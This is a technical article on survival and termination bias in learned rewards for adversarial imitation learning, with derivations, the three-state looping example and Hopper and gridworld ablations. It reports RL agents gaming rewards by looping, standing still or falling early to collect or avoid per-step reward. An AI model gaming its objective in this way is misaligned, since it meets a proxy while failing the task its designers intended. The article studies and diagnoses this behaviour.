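# Survival bias in learned rewards: when lasting longer is mistaken for imitation

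## Learned rewards, episode endings and Goodhart's law

Survival bias is a fault in some of the rewards that machine-learning systems learn from examples or from human judgements. A reward with this fault pays a system for keeping an episode going, whatever the examples show. On tasks where lasting longer usually goes with doing well, the system scores highly and can seem to have a skill that it has not learned. (Survivorship bias, the statistical error of studying only the cases that lasted, is a different matter.)

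Suppose two simulated agents each receive one point per step whatever they do, so the reward carries no information about how to do their tasks. The first is Hopper, a one-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test. Its episode ends when it falls, so it collects more reward by staying upright, which makes it look competent. The second agent moves from square to square on a grid and should walk to a goal, where its episode ends. It collects more reward by staying away from the goal, so it wanders until it reaches the time limit.

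Hopper's official scoring also rewards survival. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the robot gets one point for every step on which it is "healthy", plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques, according to the documentation page *Hopper*. Healthy means, roughly, that the torso is higher than 0.7 metres and leans by less than 0.2 radians. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, so a robot that stands still for all of it collects about 1,000 points. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of that size, about a third of the expert's, from training with a constant reward and no demonstrations.

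### States, returns and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state s of its environment (for Hopper, eleven numbers describing positions and velocities), takes an action a (three torques) and receives a number, the reward. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

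G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A constant reward r over T steps adds up to r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the gridworld agent gets a total of 9.6 if it reaches the goal in ten steps and almost 100 if it wanders for a thousand. With a reward of −1 per step, the totals are −9.6 and almost −100, so the agent does better by reaching the goal quickly.

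This arithmetic assumes that the agent receives nothing once the episode is over. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual convention for expressing this assumption, in which the agent then enters an absorbing state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. The convention does no harm when a designer chooses the other rewards with that zero in mind. A penalty of one point per step, for example, encourages an agent to leave a maze quickly because the penalties stop once it is out. But the gridworld agent's preference depends on that zero. If the absorbing state also gave one point per step, the short walk and the long one would both be worth 100, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

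An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination happens when the agent reaches an end that belongs to the task, such as success, failure or a fall. Truncation happens when something outside the task cuts the episode off, most often a time limit that the programmer set for convenience. According to Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and in that case the agent needs to observe the time remaining.

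The distinction matters in practice because many algorithms bootstrap, meaning they estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The second term drops out after a termination, because there is no next state to value, but it should stay after a truncation, because the task would have continued. Older versions of the library reported a single "done" signal for both, and code that relied on it treated reaching the time limit as a termination, with zero reward from then on. Versions since 0.26 report the two separately.

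Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper policy on episodes of only 200 steps, handling truncation correctly, and it kept hopping for at least a million steps. In another of their experiments, an agent that had no information about the remaining time and trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. The task's designers had deliberately included that bonus, so hand-written rewards can also create a survival incentive. The incentive is harder to spot in a learned reward because nobody wrote down a bonus.

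### Learning from demonstrations

For many tasks, an expert can show the right behaviour more easily than a programmer can write a reward for it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) considers the strict version of this problem, in which the learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions, cannot ask for more, and receives no reward signal.

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction, fitting a policy that outputs the expert's action for each recorded state. It uses no reward and fits each step separately, so there is no return that a longer episode could inflate. Its weakness is that a small error takes the learner into states the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. Avoiding this drift tends to take a lot of data.

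Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the inference has no unique answer. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) analyses a favourable case, in which the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Even then, its method recovers the true reward only up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which policy is optimal if the agent receives it forever. But if episodes can end and the absorbing state's reward is fixed at zero, the constant becomes a bonus or a penalty for every step the agent survives.

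Adversarial imitation learning fits the reward and the policy together, in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's.
3. Convert the discriminator's output into a reward for each of the learner's pairs.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, and go back to the first step.

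Ho and Ermon's GAIL and Fu and colleagues' AIRL both run this loop. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers have worked hard on the discriminator and much less on converting its output into a reward. That conversion introduces a good deal of survival bias.

Papers differ on whether a high discriminator output indicates the expert or the learner. From here on, D(s,a) is the probability that the state-action pair came from the expert. AIRL follows this convention, and its reward is log D − log(1 − D). In the original GAIL paper, Ho and Ermon's discriminator is high on the learner's pairs, and their policy minimises its logarithm. In the convention used here, GAIL's reward is therefore −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues write their training objective in GAIL's original convention and their reward formulas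 in the one used here.

Anyone reusing code should therefore check a trained discriminator on the demonstrations, where D should average above one half until the learner has caught up. If the labels are reversed, −log(1 − D) rewards the agent most for looking unlike the expert, but the reward is still positive at every step. On a task such as Hopper, that alone might produce a respectable score, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

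On most of the physics-based control tasks, Ho and Ermon's GAIL agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid they matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of that level. AIRL did about as well on ordinary benchmarks, and its learned reward could be reused. In one test, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged "ant", disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the old reward. The disabled ant scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy transferred directly from GAIL and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A reward that still works after such a change reflects something about moving forward. A benchmark score on the original task is weaker evidence of this, at least on tasks such as Hopper, where the score includes points for staying upright.

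### What counts as imitation

A stricter test than the score is how often the agent does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy records this for every state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times that an agent following the policy is in state s and takes action a. Some researchers, including Chirra and colleagues, multiply it by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution. Ho and Ermon note, drawing on an earlier result, that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. "True imitation" here means that the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's.

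For any reward that depends on states and actions, a policy's expected return equals the sum of ρ(s,a) · r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every such reward, including a true reward that nobody has written down. But two policies can also earn the same return while visiting quite different states, so a score near the expert's does not show that a policy imitates the expert.

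The occupancy measure also reflects episode length if it includes the absorbing state. In the gridworld with γ = 0.99, total occupancy is 100. An expert who reaches the goal in ten steps has 9.6 on the grid and 90.4 in the absorbing state, while an agent that wanders has nearly all of it on the grid. If the absorbing state is dropped and the remaining occupancy is rescaled to sum to one, this difference in totals disappears. It is also missing when a discriminator receives only equal-sized batches of ordinary pairs. The discriminator can still detect that the wanderer visits the wrong squares, but its data don't directly record that the expert finished.

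In practice nobody can match occupancy measures exactly, because a few recordings contain no visits to most pairs in a large environment. GAIL only tries to make the two sets of pairs hard to tell apart. If it succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than output one half everywhere, which is why Fu and colleagues call it unsuitable as a reward on its own. At D = ½, GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) equals log 2, about 0.69, for every pair, so the agent receives a constant reward per step, like the programmer's one point in the opening example.

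### Goodhart's law

Using episode length as a sign of skill runs into a problem similar to Goodhart's law in economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to steer the British economy by its money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing the auditing of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

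Among robots that attempt to hop, duration is a fair measure of how well they do it, since the ones that hop well also tend to stay up longer. Once training maximises duration itself, a robot can score as well by standing still as by hopping.

AI researchers use two related terms. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated without achieving what its designer intended. Reward hacking occurs when an agent increases a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, while doing badly on the true reward. Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in what they require.

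### Survival bias and termination bias

Reward bias is an incentive that comes from the form of the reward or the handling of episode endings, regardless of what the demonstrations contain. It is called survival bias when it favours longer episodes and termination bias when it favours ending early. The term excludes any incentive learned from the expert, so an agent that stays upright because the expert does so in the demonstrations is imitating.

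Whether a bias helps or hurts depends on whether the episode ends in failure or success. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, gives a standard example of each. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. Survival bias therefore helps in CartPole and hurts in MountainCar, and termination bias does the opposite. According to the documentation, an algorithm can succeed in both tasks by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". A good result on either task is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn a more complex reward.

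In some tasks, an agent can't succeed just by ending the episode quickly or by prolonging it. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, a blog post by amy12xx, describes a gridworld with a goal and lava, where touching either ends the episode. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly may step into the lava, and one rewarded for surviving has no reason to reach the goal. When the blogger trained an agent there on a reward that contained no information from the demonstrations, the agent failed to learn the task, although the same method had worked on simpler grids where every early ending was a success.

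Neither bias has any effect when the horizon is fixed, meaning that every episode lasts the same number of steps. HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated two-legged runner, has a fixed horizon. The agent cannot lengthen or shorten the episode, so a constant reward gives it the same return whether it sprints or lies still.

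## Working out from the formula whether a reward favours long or short episodes

The sum for a constant reward also gives the effect of adding a constant to any other reward. If a designer adds c at every step, the return of an episode that lasts T steps changes by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

When T is the same for every episode, all returns change by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. When T varies, a positive c adds more to the returns of long episodes than to those of short ones, and a negative c subtracts more from the returns of long episodes.

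GAIL's reward at D = ½ is log 2, or about 0.693, which is a realistic value for c. With γ = 0.99, this constant adds about 27.4 to an episode of 50 steps and about 69.3 to one of 1,000. An agent that could finish in 50 steps therefore gains about 41.9 by staying until the 1,000-step time limit, and training will push it to stay unless the rest of the reward favours finishing by more than that.

The same reasoning works for a single step. An agent next to the goal can finish now for a reward b, or idle for one step, collect c and then finish. Idling gives c + γb, which is more than b whenever b is below c/(1 − γ). With the values above, finishing at once is better only if b is more than 69.3, a hundred times the reward for one idle step.

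A smaller discount factor lowers that bar, to 6.9 at γ = 0.9, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings and found that discount factors of 0.97 to 0.99 did well on all their tasks. Finishing must be worth 33 idle steps at 0.97 and 100 at 0.99.

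Hopper's reward of one point per healthy step is a constant of this kind. *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion data to train robots to move, adds a similar constant to discourage early termination and keep the total reward above zero.

To find a bias toward long or short episodes in a learned reward, one can split the reward into its average over the learner's steps and the departures from that average. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is its expected number of steps multiplied by its average reward per step. If that average is positive, training can raise the return by increasing the reward per step or by taking more steps, and if it is negative, taking fewer steps helps. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change which episode length is favoured, but subtracting a running average can. Subtracting the average can steady training on tasks that never end,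 but where episodes can end it may turn a survival bias into a termination bias.

### Signs and averages of the common rewards

A discriminator network first computes an unbounded number called the logit, ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), then converts it into the probability D. The logit is zero at D = ½ and negative for pairs that look more like the learner's. For the best possible discriminator, the logit equals log u, where u is the pair's share of the expert's steps divided by its share of the learner's. If a pair makes up 10% of the expert's steps and 5% of the learner's, then u = 2, D = ⅔ and ℓ is about 0.69.

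AIRL uses the logit ℓ as the reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) proposes a variant called FAIRL, whose reward is −ℓ·exp(ℓ). The paper relates such rewards to divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are and equal zero only when they are identical. The reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is large when the learner often goes where the expert rarely does, and the forward KL divergence is large when the learner rarely goes where the expert often does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions symmetrically.

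| Reward | Sign at a single step | Average over the learner's steps, with the best discriminator | Divergence minimised if episodes have equal length | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), usually called GAIL | Never negative | Between 0 and 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon | Survival |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 or lower | One with no standard name | Termination |
| log D − log(1 − D), AIRL | Either | 0 or lower | Reverse KL | Termination until the learner matches the expert |
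| −ℓ·exp(ℓ), FAIRL | Positive if D is below ½, negative if above | 0 or lower if the learner visits every pair the expert does | Forward KL | Mixed |

The averages in the first three rows can be derived by writing each reward in terms of u: GAIL's reward is log(1 + u), log D is log(u/(1 + u)), and AIRL's reward is log u. The average of u over the learner's steps is at most 1, because it is the sum of the expert's shares of the pairs that the learner visits. All three functions rise more and more slowly as u grows, so Jensen's inequality implies that their averages cannot exceed their values at u = 1, which are 0.69, −0.69 and 0. The averages reach these limits when the learner matches the expert, so GAIL's average bonus for surviving is largest when the imitation is perfect.

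For FAIRL, the sign of the reward is a poor guide to whether it favours long or short episodes. The reward peaks at 0.37, at ℓ = −1, but falls to −14.8 at ℓ = 2. A single step on a pair that the expert visits much more often than the learner can therefore cancel the reward from forty other steps. Whether a longer episode has a higher total reward depends on how often the learner makes such steps.

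The link between these rewards and their divergences depends on episode length. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that if every episode has T steps, the expected return is T times the average reward under the learner's distribution of pairs, so the agent can raise its return only by raising that average. They obtain a similar result for tasks with no time limit and a constant probability of ending at each step. In Hopper or a gridworld, the policy affects when the episode ends, so the agent can also raise its return by changing T.

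The derivations also drop constants that matter when the episode length T varies. Chirra and colleagues derive the reward −log(1 − D) − log 2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, then drop the log 2 as an additive constant. This raises the reward at D = ½ from zero to 0.693, the bonus from the opening calculation. Their reward for reverse KL is the logit minus 1, and they drop the 1 as well. When all episodes have the same length, the best policy is the same with or without these constants, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either version. Restoring the log 2 would not remove the bias in other tasks, because GAIL's average reward would then be zero or negative, like AIRL's.

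You can't always tell from a method's name which reward its code uses. Orsini and colleagues attribute −log(1 − D) to GAIL and write that they had not seen log D in the literature. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL's policy as maximising log D, with D high for the expert. These rewards have opposite signs and opposite biases, so the line of code that computes the reward is a better guide than the name.

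The sign test also works for less common formulas. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compares eight. Three of them, D, its square and its square root, lie between 0 and 1 and therefore favour survival. The reward exp(D) favours survival more strongly, because it lies between 1 and 2.72, so even a step that looks nothing like the expert's earns at least 1. Wang suspects that this minimum harms learning early in training. The reward −1/D is never above −1, so it favours termination.

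A reward found by automated search can have the same bias. Chirra and colleagues had a language model repeatedly combine and revise reward formulas, and kept those that brought the learner's behaviour closest to the expert's. The winning formula, ½·D·(tanh ℓ + 1), lies between 0 and 1. It gives almost nothing for poor imitation, about 0.002 at ℓ = −2, compared with 0.127 for GAIL. But at D = ½ it gives 0.25 per step, which adds up to 25 over a very long episode at γ = 0.99. It therefore still favours survival once the imitation is reasonably good.

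### Why AIRL's reward starts out negative

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to favour short episodes because it is usually negative on the agent's own steps, which a working discriminator marks as unlike the expert's. With the best discriminator, the average reward equals minus the reverse KL divergence between learner and expert, so it is negative until the two match. It is usually lowest at the start, because an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from an expert, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out.

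Suppose that early in training the discriminator gives the learner's state-action pairs a 10% chance of coming from the expert. AIRL's reward is then −2.2 per step. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 50 steps returns about −87 and one of five steps about −11, so a robot gets a higher return by falling over quickly and ending the episode. It then has less chance to find the states where the reward would be positive.

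The effect weakens as the learner improves, but it need not disappear. Chirra and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, using GAIL's reward and their own, and recorded the logits for the pairs the agents visited during training. Many logits were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. An AIRL agent with the same logits would lose up to one point on a typical step.

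*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in simulated traffic, where a vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. With AIRL's reward, ending the episode avoids further penalties, so the learner has an incentive to crash. Earlier work added 5 to every reward to deal with this. The resulting reward is positive for any pair with D above 0.7%, which replaces the incentive to crash with a strong incentive to survive.

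The added constant helps here because it makes crashing less attractive. Konstantinidis and colleagues say it does not change which behaviour is best according to the discriminator, but that holds for episodes of equal length. They also note that the effect of a fixed constant depends on the discriminator. A sharper discriminator gives lower rewards, so the policy trained with it has less incentive to avoid collisions. A comparison of two discriminators may therefore partly reflect a difference in survival bias. To address this, they reset the constant in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. This does not remove the survival incentive, but it lets the designer choose its size.

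### The three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues use a very small task to show how a positive reward can make a worse path more profitable than the expert's. It has a start s₁, a middle state s₂ and a goal, where the episode ends. From s₁ the agent can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can go to the goal or back to s₁. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The learner's path goes back once:

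s₁ → s₂ → s₁ → s₂ → goal

The discriminator's best outputs follow from how often each move occurs:

- The move from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so D = ½ and GAIL's reward is log 2, about 0.693.
- The move from s₂ to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so D = ⅔ and the reward is log 3, about 1.099.
- The expert never moves back from s₂ to s₁, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

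Kostrikov and colleagues print the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

Loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The loop still gives a higher return than going straight to the goal, even though the discriminator identifies the backward move perfectly. Moving back gives zero reward, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the move from s₁ to s₂ again, and the delay reduces the reward for reaching the goal by only 2%.

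To find when the expert's path wins, write a for the reward from s₁ to s₂ and b for the reward for reaching the goal. The expert's return is higher if

a + γb > a + γ²a + γ³b

Subtracting a from both sides, collecting the terms in b and dividing by γ² gives

a < b(1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is about 0.022, far below a = 0.693. The ratio a/b is log 2/log 3, or 0.631 in any logarithm base, so the condition becomes γ² + 0.631γ − 1 < 0, which holds only for γ below about 0.73. At that discount, a reward ten steps away counts for about 4% of its undiscounted value, which is too little for most tasks that need planning.

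With log D the result reverses. The penalty is then 0.693 for the move from s₁ to s₂, 0.405 for the move to the goal, and unlimited for the backward move, so the expert's path has the higher return at any discount. AIRL's reward also penalises the backward move.

The example holds the rewards fixed at one moment in training. If the learner then looped forever, retraining the discriminator would keep raising the probability it assigns to the final move being the expert's, and the reward for that move would rise. At γ = 0.99 that reward would have to exceed 34.5 for finishing to return more than looping, which requires 1 − D to fall to about 10⁻¹⁵. Many implementations cannot produce such a reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for example, keep the logit between −10 and 10 in their AIRL and FAIRL experiments, a limit that would cap GAIL's reward at about 10. With that cap, retraining the discriminator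 would never make finishing the better choice.

### Looping for a longer path

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to an expert path of any length p. They assume an "oracle" discriminator, which gives a reward R whenever the agent takes the expert's action and zero otherwise. Following the expert to the goal returns

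R(1 − γᵖ)/(1 − γ)

The alternative is to follow the expert for p − 1 steps and then, instead of finishing, alternate forever between a wrong action and the expert action that undoes it. This returns

R(1 − γᵖ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + Rγᵖ/(1 − γ²)

The two paths share their first p − 1 rewards. The expert then collects one more, worth Rγᵖ⁻¹, while the looping agent starts a step later and collects a reward every other step forever. The looping agent's additional rewards are worth at least as much as the expert's if γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ of at least 0.618. R and p cancel, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the reward or the length of the path.

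For a ten-step path at γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 9.6R and the looping agent's is 54.1R. Extending the same sum to longer detours shows that an agent at this γ still gains by looping if only one step in 69, rather than every other step, earns the reward.

The thresholds of 0.618 and 0.73 come from the same inequality. If the first and final moves in the three-state example earned the same reward, a would equal b, and the expert's path would win only when γ < 0.618. The threshold in that example is 0.73 because the discriminator gives the final move a larger reward than the first.

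### Ending early to avoid penalties

A reward of log D leads to the opposite problem, because it is negative at every step. Jena and colleagues observe that the agent may then learn to fail quickly rather than complete the task.

Suppose an agent stands next to lava, with the goal p steps away. Each step along the expert's route costs e, and stepping into the lava costs n. The lava gives the better return if

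n < e(1 − γᵖ)/(1 − γ)

If D = ½ along the route, e is 0.693. For a goal ten steps away at γ = 0.99, stepping into the lava is the better choice unless the penalty for that step is more than 6.6, which requires the discriminator to give the step less than about a 0.13% chance of coming from the expert. For a robot that should stay upright for 1,000 steps, the penalty for falling would have to be more than 69.3. If the logit is limited to between −10 and 10, the penalty for any step is at most about 10, so the robot would do better by falling at once.

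### What the arguments assume about the discriminator

All these comparisons assume zero reward after the episode ends, an assumption that does not hold for methods that learn a reward for the absorbing state. They also make different assumptions about the discriminator. The three-state example uses the best possible classifier for one particular learner, while Jena and colleagues assume a discriminator that recognises the expert's action whatever the learner does. A real discriminator is a neural network trained on limited data and may give some reward to wrong actions or too little to right ones, so neither threshold predicts exactly when a real agent will start to loop.

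The looping arguments also hold only if the discriminator ignores elapsed time. The expert finishes the three-state task in two moves, so a perfect discriminator that also received the step number would give every later move a reward of zero, and looping would earn nothing extra.

Unlike survival bias, termination bias disappears with an oracle discriminator. If D were 1 for every expert action, log D would be zero along the expert's route, and the agent would have no penalties to escape. In adversarial training, however, the best discriminator gives D = 1 only to state-action pairs that the learner never visits. As the learner comes to resemble the expert, D falls towards ½ on the pairs they share, and the reward for each step along the expert's route falls towards log ½, or about −0.693.

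### When the discriminator outputs one half everywhere

*f-IRL* (2020) notes that if training succeeds completely, the discriminators of GAIL and FAIRL both end up outputting ½ for every pair. All four rewards are then constant, at 0.693 for −log(1 − D), −0.693 for log D, and zero for AIRL and FAIRL.

With a variable horizon, GAIL's constant reward gives a learner that has matched the expert an incentive to deviate. In the three-state task, a learner that copies the expert perfectly receives 0.693 for each of its two moves, a return of 1.38 at γ = 0.99, while going back once would raise the return to 2.73. When the learner starts to loop and the discriminator adapts, the rewards become those of the original example, in which looping still has the higher return, 2.44 against 1.78. Perfect imitation is therefore not stable for GAIL on this task. With log D as the reward, a robot that has learned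 to stay upright for as long as the expert does would increase its return by falling sooner. AIRL's constant is zero, which favours neither longer nor shorter episodes, but its average reward turns negative again if the learner drifts away from the expert.

An output of one half can also mean that the discriminator has learned nothing, because training has just begun, its regularisation is too strong, or its inputs do not separate expert from learner. The agent receives the same constants either way. On tasks where the expert finishes early, episode lengths can help to tell the two explanations apart, because a learner that matches the expert also finishes early. They are less informative on Hopper, where a robot can last as long as the expert by standing still.

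## Retraining with a constant reward to see what the learning contributed

A discriminator that outputs one half for every pair carries no information about the expert, so a researcher can fix the output at that value, retrain the agent and see how well it does. Whatever the agent then achieves comes from the rest of the set-up, such as the sign of the reward, the rule for ending episodes and the learning algorithm. Removing or replacing one component to see what it contributed is called an ablation.

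### Running the comparison

1. Replace the learned reward with the value its formula gives at D = ½, which is 0.693 for −log(1 − D) and −0.693 for log D. Write the number into the code. An untrained network is a poor substitute, because its outputs differ slightly from state to state.
2. Keep everything else: the learning algorithm, the networks, the discount factor, the number of training steps, the time limit and the zero reward after a termination.
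3. Train with several random seeds and evaluate the policies without exploration noise.
4. Record the true return, the share of episodes that succeed, the episode length, and whether each episode ended by termination or at the time limit. Record the same for the full method, behavioural cloning, a random policy and the expert.

Some training code subtracts a running average from the reward, which turns any constant into zero and makes the experiment meaningless. AIRL and FAIRL have the same problem because their rewards are zero at D = ½. For AIRL, a better constant is the average reward that the full method's agent received during training, which is usually negative. In methods that learn a reward for the absorbing state, fixing the discriminator at one half gives that state the same reward as every other state, so all policies have the same return.

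Two more runs are easy to add and help interpret the results. One uses a constant with the opposite sign, which shows whether the task favours long or short episodes. The other uses a reward of zero, because some algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, and this bonus can itself act as a small reward for every step survived.

If an agent trained with the constant reward scores as high as one trained with the full method, the score on that task is not evidence of imitation, and the researcher needs a different task or measure. If the constant-reward agent scores near the random policy and the full-method agent scores near the expert, the learned reward supplied something the task needed. If the constant-reward agent scores somewhere in between, the constant reward accounts for some of the full method's score, but the difference between the two agents' scores does not measure how much of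 the skill came from the demonstrations.

If both runs fail and their episodes last until the time limit on a task that the expert finishes early, survival bias is the likely cause. If both fail and their episodes end sooner than the expert's, termination bias is more likely. If the full method does worse than the run with a constant reward, the learned reward is hurting training, and the discriminator is the first thing to check.

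### Where Hopper's 1,000 points come from

Kostrikov and colleagues ran this ablation with GAIL's reward, and the agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper, a third of the expert's score. Although the agent had no demonstrations, it outperformed behavioural cloning. The evaluations use ten random seeds and ten episodes per seed.

Behavioural cloning was not hard to beat in this set-up. Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and they note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete. The original GAIL experiments also used thinned recordings, of about 50 steps each. In those experiments, behavioural cloning on Hopper scored 51 from four recordings, 1,026 from eleven and 3,384 from twenty-five. A score of 1,000 from a constant reward would beat the first, roughly tie with the second and fall well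 short of the third.

Hopper's scoring rules make it possible to check whether standing still would explain the figure. Besides the point per healthy step and the forward speed in metres per second, the score includes a torque penalty, which Gymnasium's documentation sets at 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Each of the three torques lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 3 points over a full episode. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so adding up the speeds gives the distance travelled divided by 0.008. The score of an episode with T healthy steps is therefore

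score ≈ T + 125 × (metres travelled forward)

A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores between 997 and 1,000, which fits the result. The documentation describes a newer version of Hopper than the one available in 2018. Older versions also gave the bonus on unhealthy steps, but this adds at most one point because an episode ends at the first such step.

Other behaviour could produce the same score. The expert in the original GAIL experiments scored about 3,571, which means travelling roughly 20.6 metres in a full eight-second episode. A robot that hopped at that speed and fell after 280 steps would cover about 5.8 metres and also score 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues do not report episode lengths or describe how the robot moved, so we cannot rule this out from their figure alone.

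Standing still is nevertheless the more likely explanation. A constant reward gives nothing extra for moving forward, and agents have learned to stand still even when moving was rewarded. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes training simulated robots on their standard rewards by randomly perturbing the policy and keeping the changes that help. The survival bonus led to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the researchers subtracted it during training. They also doubted that the usual pass mark for the simulated humanoid measured locomotion well, given the size of its bonus.

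*Learning to Locomote* (2020) shows how the size of the bonus affects what a policy learns. The researchers trained a two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then scored all the policies without the bonus. The default of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it stood still and neglected the other parts of the reward.

Anyone who repeats the Hopper ablation can settle the question by checking the survival, forward and torque terms of the score, which the current version of Gymnasium reports separately at every step. The healthy_reward setting can also switch off the survival bonus for evaluation. Without the bonus, a motionless robot scores about zero and the GAIL expert about 2,570, so the constant reward would no longer appear to produce a third of the expert's performance.

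### Five gridworlds with different ways to finish

On Hopper, a positive constant pushes the agent towards part of what the expert does. Jena and colleagues ran the ablation on tasks where the agent has to finish, and they tried both signs. They used five small gridworlds:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and only reaching the goal ends the episode.
- In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to get to the goal. Again, only the goal ends the episode.
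- In GoToDoor, there are four doors of different colours. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open.
- In DistShift, the agent crosses a room with lava near the walls. Touching either the lava or the goal ends the episode.

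The demonstrations were 1,000 episodes from a trained expert, each about ten steps long. The positions and colours of objects changed between episodes, so the agent could not memorise a route. Jena and colleagues trained three seeds for each reward and recorded 20 trajectories per seed, so each success rate is based on 60 trials.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
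|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), trained | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.693 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D, trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

With the positive reward, training the discriminator made almost no difference, because the agents failed either way. Even so, the discriminator may have separated expert from learner very well, but the agent still got more reward by staying in the grid, as the looping calculations predict.

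An agent trained with the constant negative reward solves Empty perfectly without any demonstrations. Each step carries a penalty of 0.693, and reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties, so the best policy is to take the shortest route there, which is also the expert's aim. A success rate of 1.00 with log D on this task therefore does not show whether the discriminator helped.

In RedBlueDoors, the same incentive makes the agent fail. Opening the blue door first ends the episode, while opening the red door first adds steps, each with a reward of −0.693. The best policy under the constant reward therefore goes straight to the blue door and never succeeds. With the trained discriminator, the success rate rises from 0.00 to 0.83, the largest gain in the table. Something in the learned reward made opening the red door first worthwhile despite the extra steps, which the constant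 reward could not do.

In DoorKey, as in Empty, the goal is the only exit, so the constant reward favours the right behaviour, yet the agents succeeded in only a quarter of the trials. The likely reason is that exploration is difficult. Until the agent happens to find the key, unlock the door and reach the goal in one episode, every episode runs to the time limit and has the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The trained reward can be higher for intermediate steps that resemble the expert's, so its success rate of 1.00 may reflect easier exploration more than a better objective.

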